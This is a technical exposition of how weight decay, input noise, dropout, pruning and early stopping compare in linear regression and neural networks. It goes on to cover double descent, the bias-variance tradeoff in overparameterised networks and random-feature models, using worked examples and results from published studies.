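If the estimate of w_j is wrong by d, each prediction is wrong by d times the input, and the summed squared error is h_j d². Least squares, which minimises only the training error, estimates w_j without bias and with variance σ²/h_j. Its expected summed squared error is therefore h_j × σ²/h_j = σ² in every direction, regardless of h_j.

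Dropping a direction sets its estimated weight to zero. The estimate no longer varies with the sample, but it is always wrong by the true weight w_j, which adds h_j w_j² to the error.

Weight decay, which statisticians call ridge regression here, multiplies the least-squares estimate of w_j by h_j/(h_j + λ), as the eigenvalue analysis showed. The average estimate therefore falls short of w_j by λw_j/(h_j + λ), and the variance is multiplied by the square of h_j/(h_j + λ).

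| Method | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | σ² |
| Dropping the direction | h w² | 0 |
| Weight decay | λ²h w²/(h + λ)² | σ²h²/(h + λ)² |

Dropping a direction lowers the error when h w² is less than σ². Tibshirani (1996) gives the same rule for uncorrelated inputs of equal size: keep a weight only if its true value exceeds the noise level. For weight decay, setting the derivative of the error with respect to λ to zero gives λ = σ²/w², which does not depend on h. At that value the error is

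σ² × h w²/(h w² + σ²)

This is always lower than both σ² and h w², but by at most half of the smaller one. A designer who knew the true weights and could give each direction its own λ would therefore never need to drop any. But weight decay normally uses one λ for all directions, and this can be the best choice for each only if the true weights all have the same size.

### Noise as a penalty in the linear problem

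Input noise of any size is an exact penalty here, because a linear prediction has no curvature. Adding noise of variance η² to each input changes the prediction by w·ξ, which has variance η² Σ w_j². Over n examples, the average cost grows by

½ nη² Σ w_j²

This is exactly weight decay with λ = nη², as Wager and colleagues also derive. (For a training error averaged over the examples, as in Bishop's formula, the strength is η² instead.)

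With n = 50 and η² = 0.08, λ is 4. If h = (100, 10, 1) and the inputs are uncorrelated, their mean squares are 2, 0.2 and 0.02. The noise variance is small next to the first of these and four times the third. The shrinkage factors are therefore 2/2.08 = 0.96, 0.2/0.28 = 0.71 and 0.02/0.10 = 0.20.

Dropout at rate δ adds a penalty of strength δ/(1 − δ) × h_j to input j, since h_j is the sum of its squares when the inputs are uncorrelated. The shrinkage factor becomes

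h_j/(h_j + h_j δ/(1 − δ)) = 1 − δ

so dropout shrinks all three weights in the same proportion, whatever their inputs' sizes. Its squared bias in each direction is δ²h w² and its variance is (1 − δ)²σ². If the designer first standardises the inputs, giving them all the same mean square, dropout and ordinary weight decay have identical solutions, as *Ridge Regularization* (2020) points out.

In both cases the penalty grows with the number of examples. Doubling n to 100 at the same η² raises λ to 8, but the best λ, σ²/w², stays the same, so the designer should halve η². A fixed dropout rate has the same drawback. Clara and colleagues give an example with uncorrelated inputs in which the dropout solution, scaled for use on clean inputs, does not approach the true weights as the number of examples grows, unless the true weights are all zero.

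### Equal weights favour the penalty

In this example, h = (100, 10, 1), σ² = 4 and the true weights are (1, 1, 1). The table gives the error from each direction, with λ = 4 for weight decay.

| h | Least squares | Dropping it | Weight decay: squared bias | Weight decay: variance | Weight decay: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 100 | 0.15 | 3.70 | 3.85 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 0.82 | 2.04 | 2.86 |
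| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Total | 12 | | 1.60 | 5.90 | 7.50 |

Least squares has an error of 12. Dropping the third direction reduces this to 9, because it replaces a variance of 4 with a squared bias of 1. Weight decay has an error of 7.50. It does slightly better than dropping in the third direction, but most of its advantage comes from the second, where it can shrink the weight by 29%, while dropping can only keep the weight unchanged or remove it.

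Weight decay does so well partly because all the weights equal 1, which makes λ = σ²/w² = 4 the best value in every direction. Input noise with n = 50 and η² = 0.08 gives the same averaged solution and so the same error of 7.50, apart from the variance that the random draws add during training.

### Useless directions favour dropping

Now let the true weights be (3, 3, 0). Least squares still has an error of 12. Dropping the third direction removes its variance and adds no bias, so the error is 8.

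For weight decay, the best λ would be 4/9 in the first two directions and infinite in the third. The best single value is λ ≈ 1.05, which gives a squared bias of 0.91, a variance of 8.14 and a total of about 9.05. This removes three quarters of the useless weight's variance, but shrinking that weight further would add more error in the useful second direction than it would remove in the third.

A third set of weights, (0.2, 0.63, 2), suits dropout because h w² is about 4 in every direction, so the three inputs contribute about equally to the predictions even though the inputs differ in size. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 gives an error of 6. Weight decay at its best λ of 10 gives 8.68, because it shrinks the third weight too much and the first too little.

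The following table gives the lowest error that each method can reach on the three problems.

| True weights | Least squares | Dropping directions | Weight decay or input noise | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 12 | 9 | 7.50 | 10.83 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 12 | 8 | 9.05 | 11.86 |
| (0.2, 0.63, 2) | 12 | 12 | 8.68 | 6 |

So weight decay and input noise work best when the true weights are of similar size. Dropping works best when a few directions matter and the rest do not, and dropout works best when the inputs matter equally but come in different units. A poorly chosen dropout rate can greatly increase the error. At a rate of 0.5, the error on the problem with weights (1, 1, 1) would be 30.75.

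Simulations with more inputs gave similar results. Tibshirani generated data sets of 20 examples with eight correlated inputs and chose all settings by five-fold cross-validation. When all eight weights were 0.85, the median error was 2.30 for ridge regression, 6.50 for least squares and 9.05 for subset selection, which searches for the best group of inputs and drops the others. When one weight was 5 and the other seven were zero, the error was 0.64 for subset selection, 2.89 for least squares and 3.53 for ridge regression, so the ridge penalty increased the error. Setting λ to zero would have matched least squares, but cross-validation chose values that did worse.

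### The factor-of-four theorem

*A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (Dhillon, Foster and colleagues, 2011) compares weight decay with a rule that drops some directions instead of shrinking them. Using the same λ as weight decay, the rule estimates the weight of each direction with h_j ≥ λ by least squares and drops the rest. The paper proves that, for any λ, the rule's total error is at most four times that of weight decay.

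The proof compares the two methods direction by direction. If the rule keeps a direction, its error is σ², and the error of weight decay is at least its variance, σ²h²/(h + λ)². The ratio is therefore at most

(h + λ)²/h² = (1 + λ/h)² ≤ 4

because λ ≤ h. If the rule drops a direction, its error is h w², and the error of weight decay is at least its squared bias, λ²h w²/(h + λ)². The ratio is then at most (1 + h/λ)², which is below 4 because h < λ. Since no direction exceeds the limit, neither does the total.

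With weights (1, 1, 1) and λ = 4, the rule drops the third direction and the ratio is 9/7.50 = 1.2. A ratio of exactly 4 requires a direction with h = λ and w = 0. The rule keeps that direction, which adds σ² to the error, while weight decay reduces this contribution to σ²/4.

No such limit exists in the other direction. Dhillon and colleagues construct problems in which weight decay does arbitrarily worse. One version has σ² = 1, a single useful direction with h = 10 and w = 11, and 1,000 useless directions with h = 1. Any threshold between 1 and 10 drops all the useless directions and leaves an error of 1, while least squares has an error of 1,001. Suppressing the 1,000 small variances with weight decay takes a large λ, which also shrinks the one useful weight, so the lowest possible error with weight decay is about 127.

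They also measured the ratio in simulations with 100 inputs and 20 to 110 examples, and on a digit dataset and a brain–computer interface dataset. It never exceeded 4 and was often below 1. The simulations drew every true weight from the same Gaussian distribution, and in that setting weight decay with the right λ is the best possible method on average. The ratios below 1 there probably come from values of λ that were far from the best. The true weights for the real datasets were unknown, so Dhillon and colleagues substituted a least-squares fit to all the examples.

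Dicker, Foster and Hsu (2016), in *Kernel ridge vs. principal component regression*, found a related difference in more flexible models, where some methods adapt better than others when the true function is especially regular. Weight decay is limited because it shrinks even the weights that the data determine well, leaving a squared bias of about λ²w²/h in a direction with large h. Dropping does not shrink those weights.

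### Knowing what to drop

The theorem concerns directions, which are combinations of inputs, and dropping a direction does not necessarily make a network smaller. In the pruning example with weights of 1 and 0.5, the poorly determined direction was the difference between the two weights. Dropping it would set both weights to 0.75 and remove neither.

The rule also depends only on h, whereas the benefit of dropping a direction depends on h w². Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, recount a long disagreement among statisticians about whether this matters. Mosteller and Tukey thought that directions with small h were unlikely to be important, because "nature can be tricky, but not downright mean." Jolliffe disagreed and collected real counterexamples. van der Veen (2023), in *A note on the variance in principal component regression*,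 adds that the eigenvalues alone are not enough to determine whether a dropped direction was important. If it was, dropping it can make even the variance higher than that of least squares. The formulas above exclude this because they hold σ² fixed, whereas in practice the unexplained part of the targets grows when an important direction is missing.

Green and Romanov studied problems in which the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the directions computed from the training data can differ a lot from the true ones. They found that even when the true weights lie entirely within a few leading directions, the best choice may be to keep a few of the computed directions, a certain fraction of them, or all of them. The best choice depends on the number of inputs and examples, the strength of the leading directions and the label noise.

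A designer can also use the targets to decide which directions to drop, as subset selection and most pruning methods do. The choice then depends on the label noise, which adds variance that the formulas do not include. Suppose ten directions are all useless. Keeping one chosen without looking at the targets adds an error of σ². Keeping the one with the largest estimated effect adds about 3.8σ², because the search picks the direction that best fits the noise. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu, 2017) makes the same point about groups of inputs, noting that when no input matters, the best-fitting group of a given size has the worst predictions of all groups of that size.

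Tibshirani's simulations show how unstable the selection can be. In a problem where three of the eight inputs mattered, subset selection found exactly those three in 24% of cases and missed at least one of them in 46.5%.

The damage depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the variation in the targets due to the inputs with the variation due to label noise. Mazumder and colleagues simulated 40 examples with 60 inputs, five of which mattered. Subset selection predicted best when the ratio was high, and ridge regression when it was 0.5. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) extended a set of simulations in which subset selection had consistently beaten the lasso, which is linear regression with the absolute-value penalty. In the extended set, subset selection generally beat the lasso at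 high ratios and lost to it at low ones.

The error of 8 for weights (3, 3, 0) therefore depends on the designer already knowing which direction is useless. With strong signals this is nearly true, since the two useful directions have h w² of 900 and 90, against a σ² of 4. With weak signals a penalty is safer, because the designer does not have to choose which directions to remove.

### Bishop's case for the penalty

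In the companion paper, Bishop gives five reasons for preferring a penalty to a smaller network, early stopping or noise, and some remain more convincing than others.

Penalties can use prior knowledge, as in the character-recognition example, but so can the other two routes. If the input noise has covariance matrix C instead of equal variance in all directions, the average cost of a linear model grows by ½n wᵀCw, so noise can reproduce any penalty that is quadratic in the weights. For the problem with weights (3, 3, 0), a designer who knew that the third direction was useless could add noise of variance 2 to that input alone. With 50 examples this gives λ = 100 in the third direction and zero in the others, and the error is 8.00. Using a separate λ or dropping the direction would do as well, because the gain comes from knowing that the direction is useless.

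Bishop also argues that a continuous λ is easier to tune than a whole number of hidden units, and the linear problem supports this. With weights (1, 1, 1), halving λ from 4 to 2 raises the error from 7.50 to 7.83, and doubling it to 8 raises the error to 8.03. Dropping zero, one, two or three directions gives errors of 12, 9, 15 and 111, so dropping two directions instead of one raises the error by two thirds. But this argument favours regularisation only over structural stabilisation, since the noise variance and the dropout rate are continuous too.

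A continuous setting still has to be chosen from data. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) reports simulations in which ridge regression had almost the same prediction error whether λ was set by leave-one-out cross-validation or to minimise the worst-case error. Both versions did better than least squares, especially when the inputs explained little of the variation in the targets. Cross-validation can also choose badly, as it did in Tibshirani's problem with a single large weight, though he had only 20 examples.

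Bishop's third reason is that the result of early stopping depends on the starting weights. In linear regression, theory now favours early stopping. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues compared ridge regression with gradient descent that starts from zero and uses the whole training set at each step (*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, 2025). They proved that for every λ there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's error is at most a constant multiple of ridge regression's. An earlier theorem gave a constant of 1.69, but only for true weights with no preferred direction. The new result removes that condition, but its constant may be larger, and it assumes that the true relationship is linear and the signal-to-noise ratio is limited.

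Ridge regression, however, can be much worse than gradient descent, even with the best λ, when the true weights are concentrated in the leading directions. In one family of problems that Wu and colleagues analyse, the eigenvalues fall as 1/j² and the useful signal is strongly concentrated. The error of ridge regression falls no faster than n^(−0.8), while that of gradient descent falls at least as fast as n^(−0.89). At these rates, a hundredfold increase in data would reduce the error of ridge regression about 40-fold and that of gradient descent about 60-fold.

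The same effect appears on a small scale in the three-direction problems. Early stopping separates the well-determined directions from the others more sharply than weight decay does, so the useful weights keep nearly their full size. With very small steps and the best stopping time, early stopping has an error of 8.10 for weights (3, 3, 0), compared with 8 for dropping the useless direction and 9.05 for weight decay. For weights (1, 1, 1), where weight decay is ideal, the error is 7.69 with early stopping and 7.50 with weight decay.

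Bishop's point about starting weights still holds for neural networks, where training cannot start from zero and different runs reach different solutions. The theorem also does not cover every fast way of training. Wu and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent using each example only once does far better than ridge regression on some problems and far worse on others.

Bishop objects that noise injection takes too much computation when used with batch optimisers, which use the whole training set at every step and need a fixed cost function. Approximating the average over the noise then requires many noisy copies of each example. Bishop's comparison, on data from oil pipelines, used ten copies, so each pass through the data took about ten times as long. Training in small batches doesn't need these copies, because the average over the noise builds up over the course of training. Drawing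 one random vector per example takes very little computation, whereas computing the gradient of the slope penalty requires an extended form of back-propagation, the procedure that computes the gradient of the training error.

The random draws still leave variance in the final weights. For dropout in linear regression, averaging the weights over all training steps removes this variance, but Clara and colleagues show that averaging also slows convergence, so the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps instead of exponentially.

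Bishop argues that practical problems usually need several penalties with separate strengths, which the other methods cannot easily imitate. Separate strengths do help in the linear problem. If each direction had its own best λ, the error for weights (3, 3, 0) would be 7.81, compared with 8 from dropping and 9.05 from a single λ. For weights (0.2, 0.63, 2), the error would be 6, the same as dropout's.

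But noise can also give each weight its own penalty strength. Giving input j its own noise variance η_j² produces λ_j = nη_j². *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) derives the corresponding result for dropout on individual weights. If training keeps weight j with probability α_j and rescales it accordingly, its penalty strength is proportional to 1/α_j − 1. This factor is 0.25 for a weight kept 80% of the time and 4 for one kept 20% of the time. Methods that adjust α_j during training therefore adjust each weight's penalty separately. Dropping directions is the extreme case, in which every λ_j is either zero or infinite.

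For both penalties and noise, the harder problem is choosing good values for so many strengths. The best λ_j is σ²/w_j², which depends on the weight being estimated. Estimating each λ_j from the same noisy data brings back some of the variance the penalty was meant to remove, much as searching for the best group of inputs does.

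## Networks with more parameters than training examples

The linear problem in the previous section had three weights and many more examples. Modern image classifiers often have far more weights than training images, yet the larger ones often have lower test errors. The variance estimate σ²p/n does not apply here because it assumes that the data determine every weight.

### Early signs in the 1990s

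A common rule in the 1990s was that a network should have fewer parameters than training examples. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, tested this rule on data generated by a random network with 20 inputs and ten hidden units. They trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on 2,000 examples, with ten runs per size and no weight decay or early stopping. The average test error was lowest at 40 hidden units, or 881 parameters, although 221 parameters were enough to fit the data perfectly.

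They also trained networks to recognise ten people from five photographs each, or 50 examples in total. The smallest network had 7,810 parameters and the largest had 18,210, which is 364 times the number of examples. The largest had the lowest error on both the training and the test photographs. Training all the networks for twice as long changed little.

Lawrence and colleagues attributed the result to optimisation. None of the ten-unit networks reached zero training error, although it was possible for them, and the larger networks came closer because extra weights make training less likely to get stuck. The researchers expected the larger networks' advantage to disappear if the small ones could be trained perfectly. The experiments therefore contradict the rule about size but do not show that variance falls as networks grow.

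In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000) trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven problems with 100 to 1,000 training examples. With early stopping, networks that were too large did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. Making a network slightly too small hurt performance more than making it far too large.

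To find out why, they compared the predictions of an 800-unit network during training with those of the best smaller networks. On the task of pronouncing English text, the large network's predictions were closest first to those of the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit network, then the best 50-unit network, and so on. Early stopping could therefore halt training when the large network resembled a smaller one of the right size. The result depended on the training method. Conjugate gradient, a faster optimiser, reached a lower training error on a test curve but overfitted its smoother part.

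### The peak and the second descent

These experiments stopped early or never reached zero training error. If a model trains until it fits its data as well as it can, its test error often falls twice as the model grows. The error first falls because bias falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training example. Beyond the threshold, the test error falls again while the training error stays at zero. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) calls this the double descent curve. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon to three decades earlier and notes that it also occurs in linear models.

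Beyond the threshold, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, so the test error depends on which set training produces. Suppose a linear model has two weights and a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. The weights (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly, with sums of squares of 25, 6.25 and 5. Of all the weights that fit, (1, 2) has the lowest sum of squares, which makes it the smallest-norm solution.

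Gradient descent that starts from zero finds this smallest-norm solution without any penalty. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of the training input, so here the weights stay proportional to (1, 2). With more examples, the weights never move along directions with h_j = 0, about which the data contain no information. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) also describes the smallest-norm solution as the limit of weight decay as λ approaches zero.

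A second example shows why extra weights can reduce variance. Take one training example with p inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and a label error of e. The smallest-norm solution spreads this error evenly, adding e/p times its input to each weight. On a new example with independent signs, these contributions mostly cancel, and the label error adds a variance of only e²/p. With e = 1, that is 0.1 for ten inputs and 0.001 for 1,000. But the solution also spreads the true pattern across all the weights, so on average it recovers only 1/p of each true weight.

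### Variance on both sides of the peak

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact error for linear regression with independent standard Gaussian inputs. The error here is the expected squared difference between the prediction and the true average target at a new input. The previous section measured error at the training inputs.

New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the variance of the prediction is the sum of the weights' variances, σ²/h_j, over the directions that the data determine. Averaged over random training inputs, this sum is

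σ²p/(n − p − 1) if p is at most n − 2

σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p is at least n + 2

and infinite in between. Beyond the peak, the smallest-norm solution also misses the part of the true weight vector that lies outside the n directions covered by the examples. If the true vector has length 1, this adds 1 − n/p to the error. The table uses n = 100 and σ² = 1.

| Inputs p | Variance from label noise | Error from missed directions | Total |
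|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

The smallest nonzero eigenvalue explains the peak. For large random data sets it is about (√n − √p)², which gives 8.6 for p = 50, 0.26 for p = 90 and 467 for p = 1,000. At p = 90, the direction with the smallest eigenvalue alone adds about 3.8 to the variance, because the data barely determine the weight along it but least squares still fits the noise there. With 1,000 inputs, the data determine the weight well along every direction they cover.

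The third column is the squared bias if the training inputs are fixed and only the label noise varies. If the inputs vary too, as in the definition of variance used so far, the column includes both squared bias and variance. The average solution is then n/p times the true weights, so the squared bias is (1 − n/p)². The remaining (n/p)(1 − n/p) is variance, because different training sets determine different parts of the weight vector. At p = 1,000, the 0.90 is 0.81 squared bias plus 0.09 variance.

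### Why this model does not favour very large sizes

The second descent is real, but it ends with the smallest-norm solution at 1,000 inputs having a slightly higher error than a model that always predicts zero, which has an error of 1 on this problem. Further down the table, the true pattern spreads over more inputs while the number of examples stays at 100, so the task itself becomes harder.

In practice, enlarging a network usually gives it more features for describing the same task. Belkin and colleagues also studied this situation. In their example, 100 inputs all affect the target, the true weight vector has length 1, and σ² is 0.04. The model is trained on 40 examples and uses only p of the inputs. The omitted inputs act as extra label noise because the model cannot explain their effect, so there is a peak even when the labels contain no errors.

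The next table applies their formulas to two ways of choosing the inputs. In the first, the designer chooses at random. In the second, the squared weights fall as 1/j² and the designer knows the order, so chooses the most important inputs first. The errors in the table include the label noise of 0.04.

| Inputs included | Random choice | Most important first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.23 |
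| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 50 | 3.04 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the inputs are chosen at random, the best model uses all 100 and beats every model with fewer inputs than examples. When they are chosen in the known order, the best model uses 14 inputs and has an error of about 0.12, as the classical advice suggests. A very large model is therefore a good choice when useful features are plentiful and the designer cannot tell which matter most. Belkin and colleagues prove that the random-choice model does best at full size only if the squared length of the true weights, divided by σ², exceeds a threshold. In this example the threshold is about 1.7 and the ratio is 25.

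Hastie, Montanari and colleagues reproduced the continuing fall in error seen as neural networks grow. In their model, a few hidden variables determine the target, and each input is a noisy measurement of some combination of them. Each added input gives more information about the same hidden variables, just as averaging more thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature. For natural settings, the error falls steadily beyond the threshold and is lowest for infinitely many inputs.

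### How weight decay removes the peak

The peak comes from directions with very small eigenvalues, which are the ones weight decay shrinks most. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that the best penalty strength in the Gaussian problem is

λ = pσ²/‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the squared length of the true weight vector. This is the earlier rule λ = σ²/w_j² with ‖w‖²/p as the typical squared weight, and it does not depend on the number of examples. The error with this λ is the average of

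σ² Σ 1/(h_j + λ)

over all p directions. At p = 90 the best λ is 90, so the direction with h = 0.26 contributes about 0.011 instead of 3.8. The total error falls from 10 to about 0.59.

Without a penalty, extra data can also increase the error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines a model of fixed size as the number of examples grows. The table shows this effect for a model with 110 weights, σ² = 1 and a true weight vector of length 1. The last column gives approximations for large random data sets.

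| Examples | No penalty | Weight decay, λ = 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 1.24 | 0.44 |

Without a penalty, going from 50 to 100 examples multiplies the error by eight, because the model reaches the interpolation threshold. With the best λ, the error falls throughout, and Nakkiran and colleagues proved that it always does in this setting. An extra example cannot lower any eigenvalue, so no term of the sum can grow. The same holds for any λ above the best one.

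Their second theorem covers models that reduce the inputs to d randomly chosen directions and then apply weight decay. With the best λ, increasing the model size d never increases the error. In experiments with image classifiers, tuned weight decay also reduced or removed the peak. The theorems require equal variance in all input directions, and Nakkiran and colleagues constructed an exception with non-Gaussian inputs and a noise level that varies between examples. For Gaussian inputs of unequal variance, they only conjecture that more data never hurts, though their numerical checks support this.

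Hastie, Montanari and colleagues proved that, for large data sets, choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation works as well as knowing the best λ. They also found that in their model with a few hidden variables, the best λ approaches zero when the model is very large, so the smallest-norm solution needs no further penalty.

### Width as a hidden penalty

Reducing the size of a network can have the same average effect as strengthening a penalty. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, proved this for networks whose hidden units keep their random starting weights, so that training adjusts only the output weights. Such a model has M random features, one per hidden unit. On average over the random features, a model with M features and penalty λ makes nearly the same predictions as an infinitely wide one with a larger penalty λ_eff, where

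λ_eff = λ + λ_eff × n_eff/M

Here n_eff is the effective number of parameters, meaning the number the data would determine in the infinitely wide model at λ_eff. It is the sum of d_i/(d_i + λ_eff) over that model's n eigenvalues d_i. Rearranging gives λ_eff = λ/(1 − n_eff/M), so the hidden penalty is strong when n_eff is close to M, the number of features in the finite model.

Suppose there are 100 examples, all the eigenvalues are 1, and λ is 0.1.

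| Features M | λ_eff | Shrinkage factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Infinite | 0.10 | 0.91 |

With 50 features, λ_eff would be 1 even if λ were almost zero, and the factor would be 0.5. Fifty features can fit only 50 of the 100 directions in the training targets, and since the features are random, each direction keeps half its size on average. A narrow model therefore needs a smaller λ to imitate a wide one with a given penalty. Jacot and colleagues checked the result on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST and found that the average narrow model and the matching infinitely wide model had almost identical test errors.

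The equivalence applies only to the average over random features, so a single small random-feature model has the bias of a penalised large one plus extra variance from the features it drew. Noise injection likewise adds variance that an explicit penalty does not. The variance from the random features becomes very large when M is close to the number of examples and λ is close to zero, which produces the peak, and it vanishes as M grows.

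### Bias and variance measured in real networks

Until 2018, almost no one had measured bias and variance in neural networks since Geman and colleagues, whose digit networks had shown a dip in variance at the largest sizes. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) took this as a reason to repeat the experiment in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on three image datasets, on a sample of only 100 MNIST digits, and on a noisy wave with 80 examples. They used no weight decay or dropout and generally kept training long after the networks had fitted the training data perfectly. For each width, they trained 50 networks on resampled versions of the training set.

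Both bias and variance fell on every task as the networks became wider. For the wave, networks with 10,000 hidden units learned nearly the same curve from each sample, whereas networks with 15 units learned very different ones. On the 100 digits, however, bias fell steadily only when Neal and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each width.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found a more complicated pattern, in which bias fell steadily with width but variance first rose and then fell. They trained ResNet-34 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at widths from one eighth to four times the standard, using separate halves of the data (25,000 images each) to measure variance. They obtained the same shapes with other architectures and datasets and with cross-entropy loss, and saw the hump in variance in Neal and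 colleagues' plots too.

The test error is the sum of the bias and variance curves, so its shape depends on their relative size. With squared error and ordinary labels, bias was usually much larger than variance, and the test error fell as the networks grew. When Yang and colleagues replaced 10% or 20% of the labels with random ones, the hump in variance grew large enough to produce double descent. Stronger weight decay lowered the variance. With cross-entropy loss, variance outweighed bias even with ordinary labels, and the test error also rose and then fell as the networks grew.

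Yang and colleagues also analysed a linear network with random weights in its first layer. When data are plentiful and the penalty is nearly zero, a network with M hidden units and d inputs captures, on average, a fraction γ = M/d of the true weights. For γ up to 1, the squared bias is (1 − γ)² and the variance is γ(1 − γ).

| γ | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
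| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variance peaks when M is half of d, but the total error falls steadily. There is no label noise here, and all the variance comes from the random choice of the first layer.

Deeper ResNets had lower bias but higher variance, though the differences in variance were only about 0.01. Yang and colleagues suggest that adding layers may eventually stop helping because of this rise in variance. Neal and colleagues also report that variance falls with width but not with depth.

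### Where the variance comes from

Two networks can differ because they saw different training data or because they started from different random weights. Neal and colleagues separated these sources of variance by training ten networks from different starting weights on each of ten training sets. They averaged the ten networks' predictions for each training set, and the variance due to the training data is the variance between these averages. The variance due to optimisation is the variance among networks trained on the same set, averaged over the sets. As width increased, the variance due to the data rose slowly and levelled off. The variance due to optimisation fell, because very wide networks trained on the same data make similar predictions whatever their starting weights, and the total variance fell too.

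This split assigns any interaction between data and starting weights to optimisation. Suppose a prediction is s × o, where s depends only on the training set, o depends only on the starting weights, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The variance is 1. Averaging over the starting weights gives zero for every training set, which leaves no variance due to data. Averaging over training sets first would leave none due to the starting weights. The variance comes entirely from the interaction, but either split assigns it all to one source. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) argues that explaining the peak requires a more detailed breakdown.

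*Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) analyses networks in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model with random features. The bias and the variance due to the training sample change abruptly at the interpolation threshold and then stay constant as the network grows. The second descent must therefore come from the random starting weights and the label noise. Work by Geiger and others, cited by Jacot and colleagues, supports this account. Averaging several networks with different starting weights suppressed the peak, and the error then stayed constant beyond the threshold, so averaging narrower networks can give much of the benefit of a wider one.

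### Pruning through the peak

Pruning a network that is well above the interpolation threshold moves it back towards the peak in test error. He, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Sparse Double Descent* that this can make overfitting worse. They trained a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, after replacing 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels with wrong ones. In each round of pruning, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to the values they had near the start of training, and retrained the network.

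At low sparsity, little changed. Near the threshold, where the networks could only just fit the training labels, test accuracy fell although training accuracy was still high. At higher sparsity, generally above 90%, the networks could no longer memorise the wrong labels, and test accuracy rose well above that of the dense network. When too few weights remained, training and test accuracy both collapsed. With more wrong labels, test accuracy began to fall at a lower sparsity and peaked at a higher one.

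He and colleagues found the pattern whether they deleted the smallest weights, used gradients to choose which weights to delete, or deleted weights at random, so it does not depend on which weights remain. It also persisted under three other ways of retraining. The *SAFE* experiment with 25% wrong labels, described earlier, showed the same rise and fall.

A designer who tries only mild pruning on noisy data may see test accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that pruning does not work. Early stopping reduces this risk. When He and colleagues recorded the best test accuracy during training instead of the final one, the dip near the threshold nearly disappeared. They also rarely saw the dip on clean labels, perhaps because it is then too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

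They tested two explanations. One was that pruning leads to flatter minima, which many researchers associate with good generalisation. But when they restored the deleted weights and continued training with a small learning rate, the networks left the sparse solutions and overfitted badly, so those solutions were not stable minima of the dense network. They prefer the explanation that networks that end up further from their starting weights can memorise more. On MNIST, this distance peaked where test accuracy was lowest. On CIFAR-100, the relationship was weaker, and they suggest that normalisation layers, which let weights grow without changing the output, distort the distance. This correlation does not show that limiting the distance would prevent the drop in test accuracy.

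### What newer theory changes

Recent papers mostly question parameter count as the horizontal axis. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity for nonlinear models, and that double descent should not appear under common practices such as early stopping. This may be why studies of language models of increasing size generally do not show it. In the linear problem, the effective number of parameters is a better guide. With λ = 110 and 100 examples, the model with 110 weights is far from its peak even though it has about as many weights as examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* makes a similar point about the second descent, in which larger models fit the training data equally well but can be easier to compress.

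Belkin and colleagues proved that the peak occurs in a simple, noise-free model built from Fourier series. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) develops tools for analysing such models in the limit of large size.

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, added training time to the theory. They analysed linear models whose eigenvalues fall off as a power law, as those of natural images and text do. As in Bishop's analysis of early stopping, the model learns the directions with large eigenvalues first, but here the directions interact and slow one another down. The error in the average prediction shrinks with time, but random fluctuations between runs grow and reinforce one another, so the test error falls and then rises again. Their formulas relate the best stopping time to the penalty strength and to how fast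 the eigenvalues fall.

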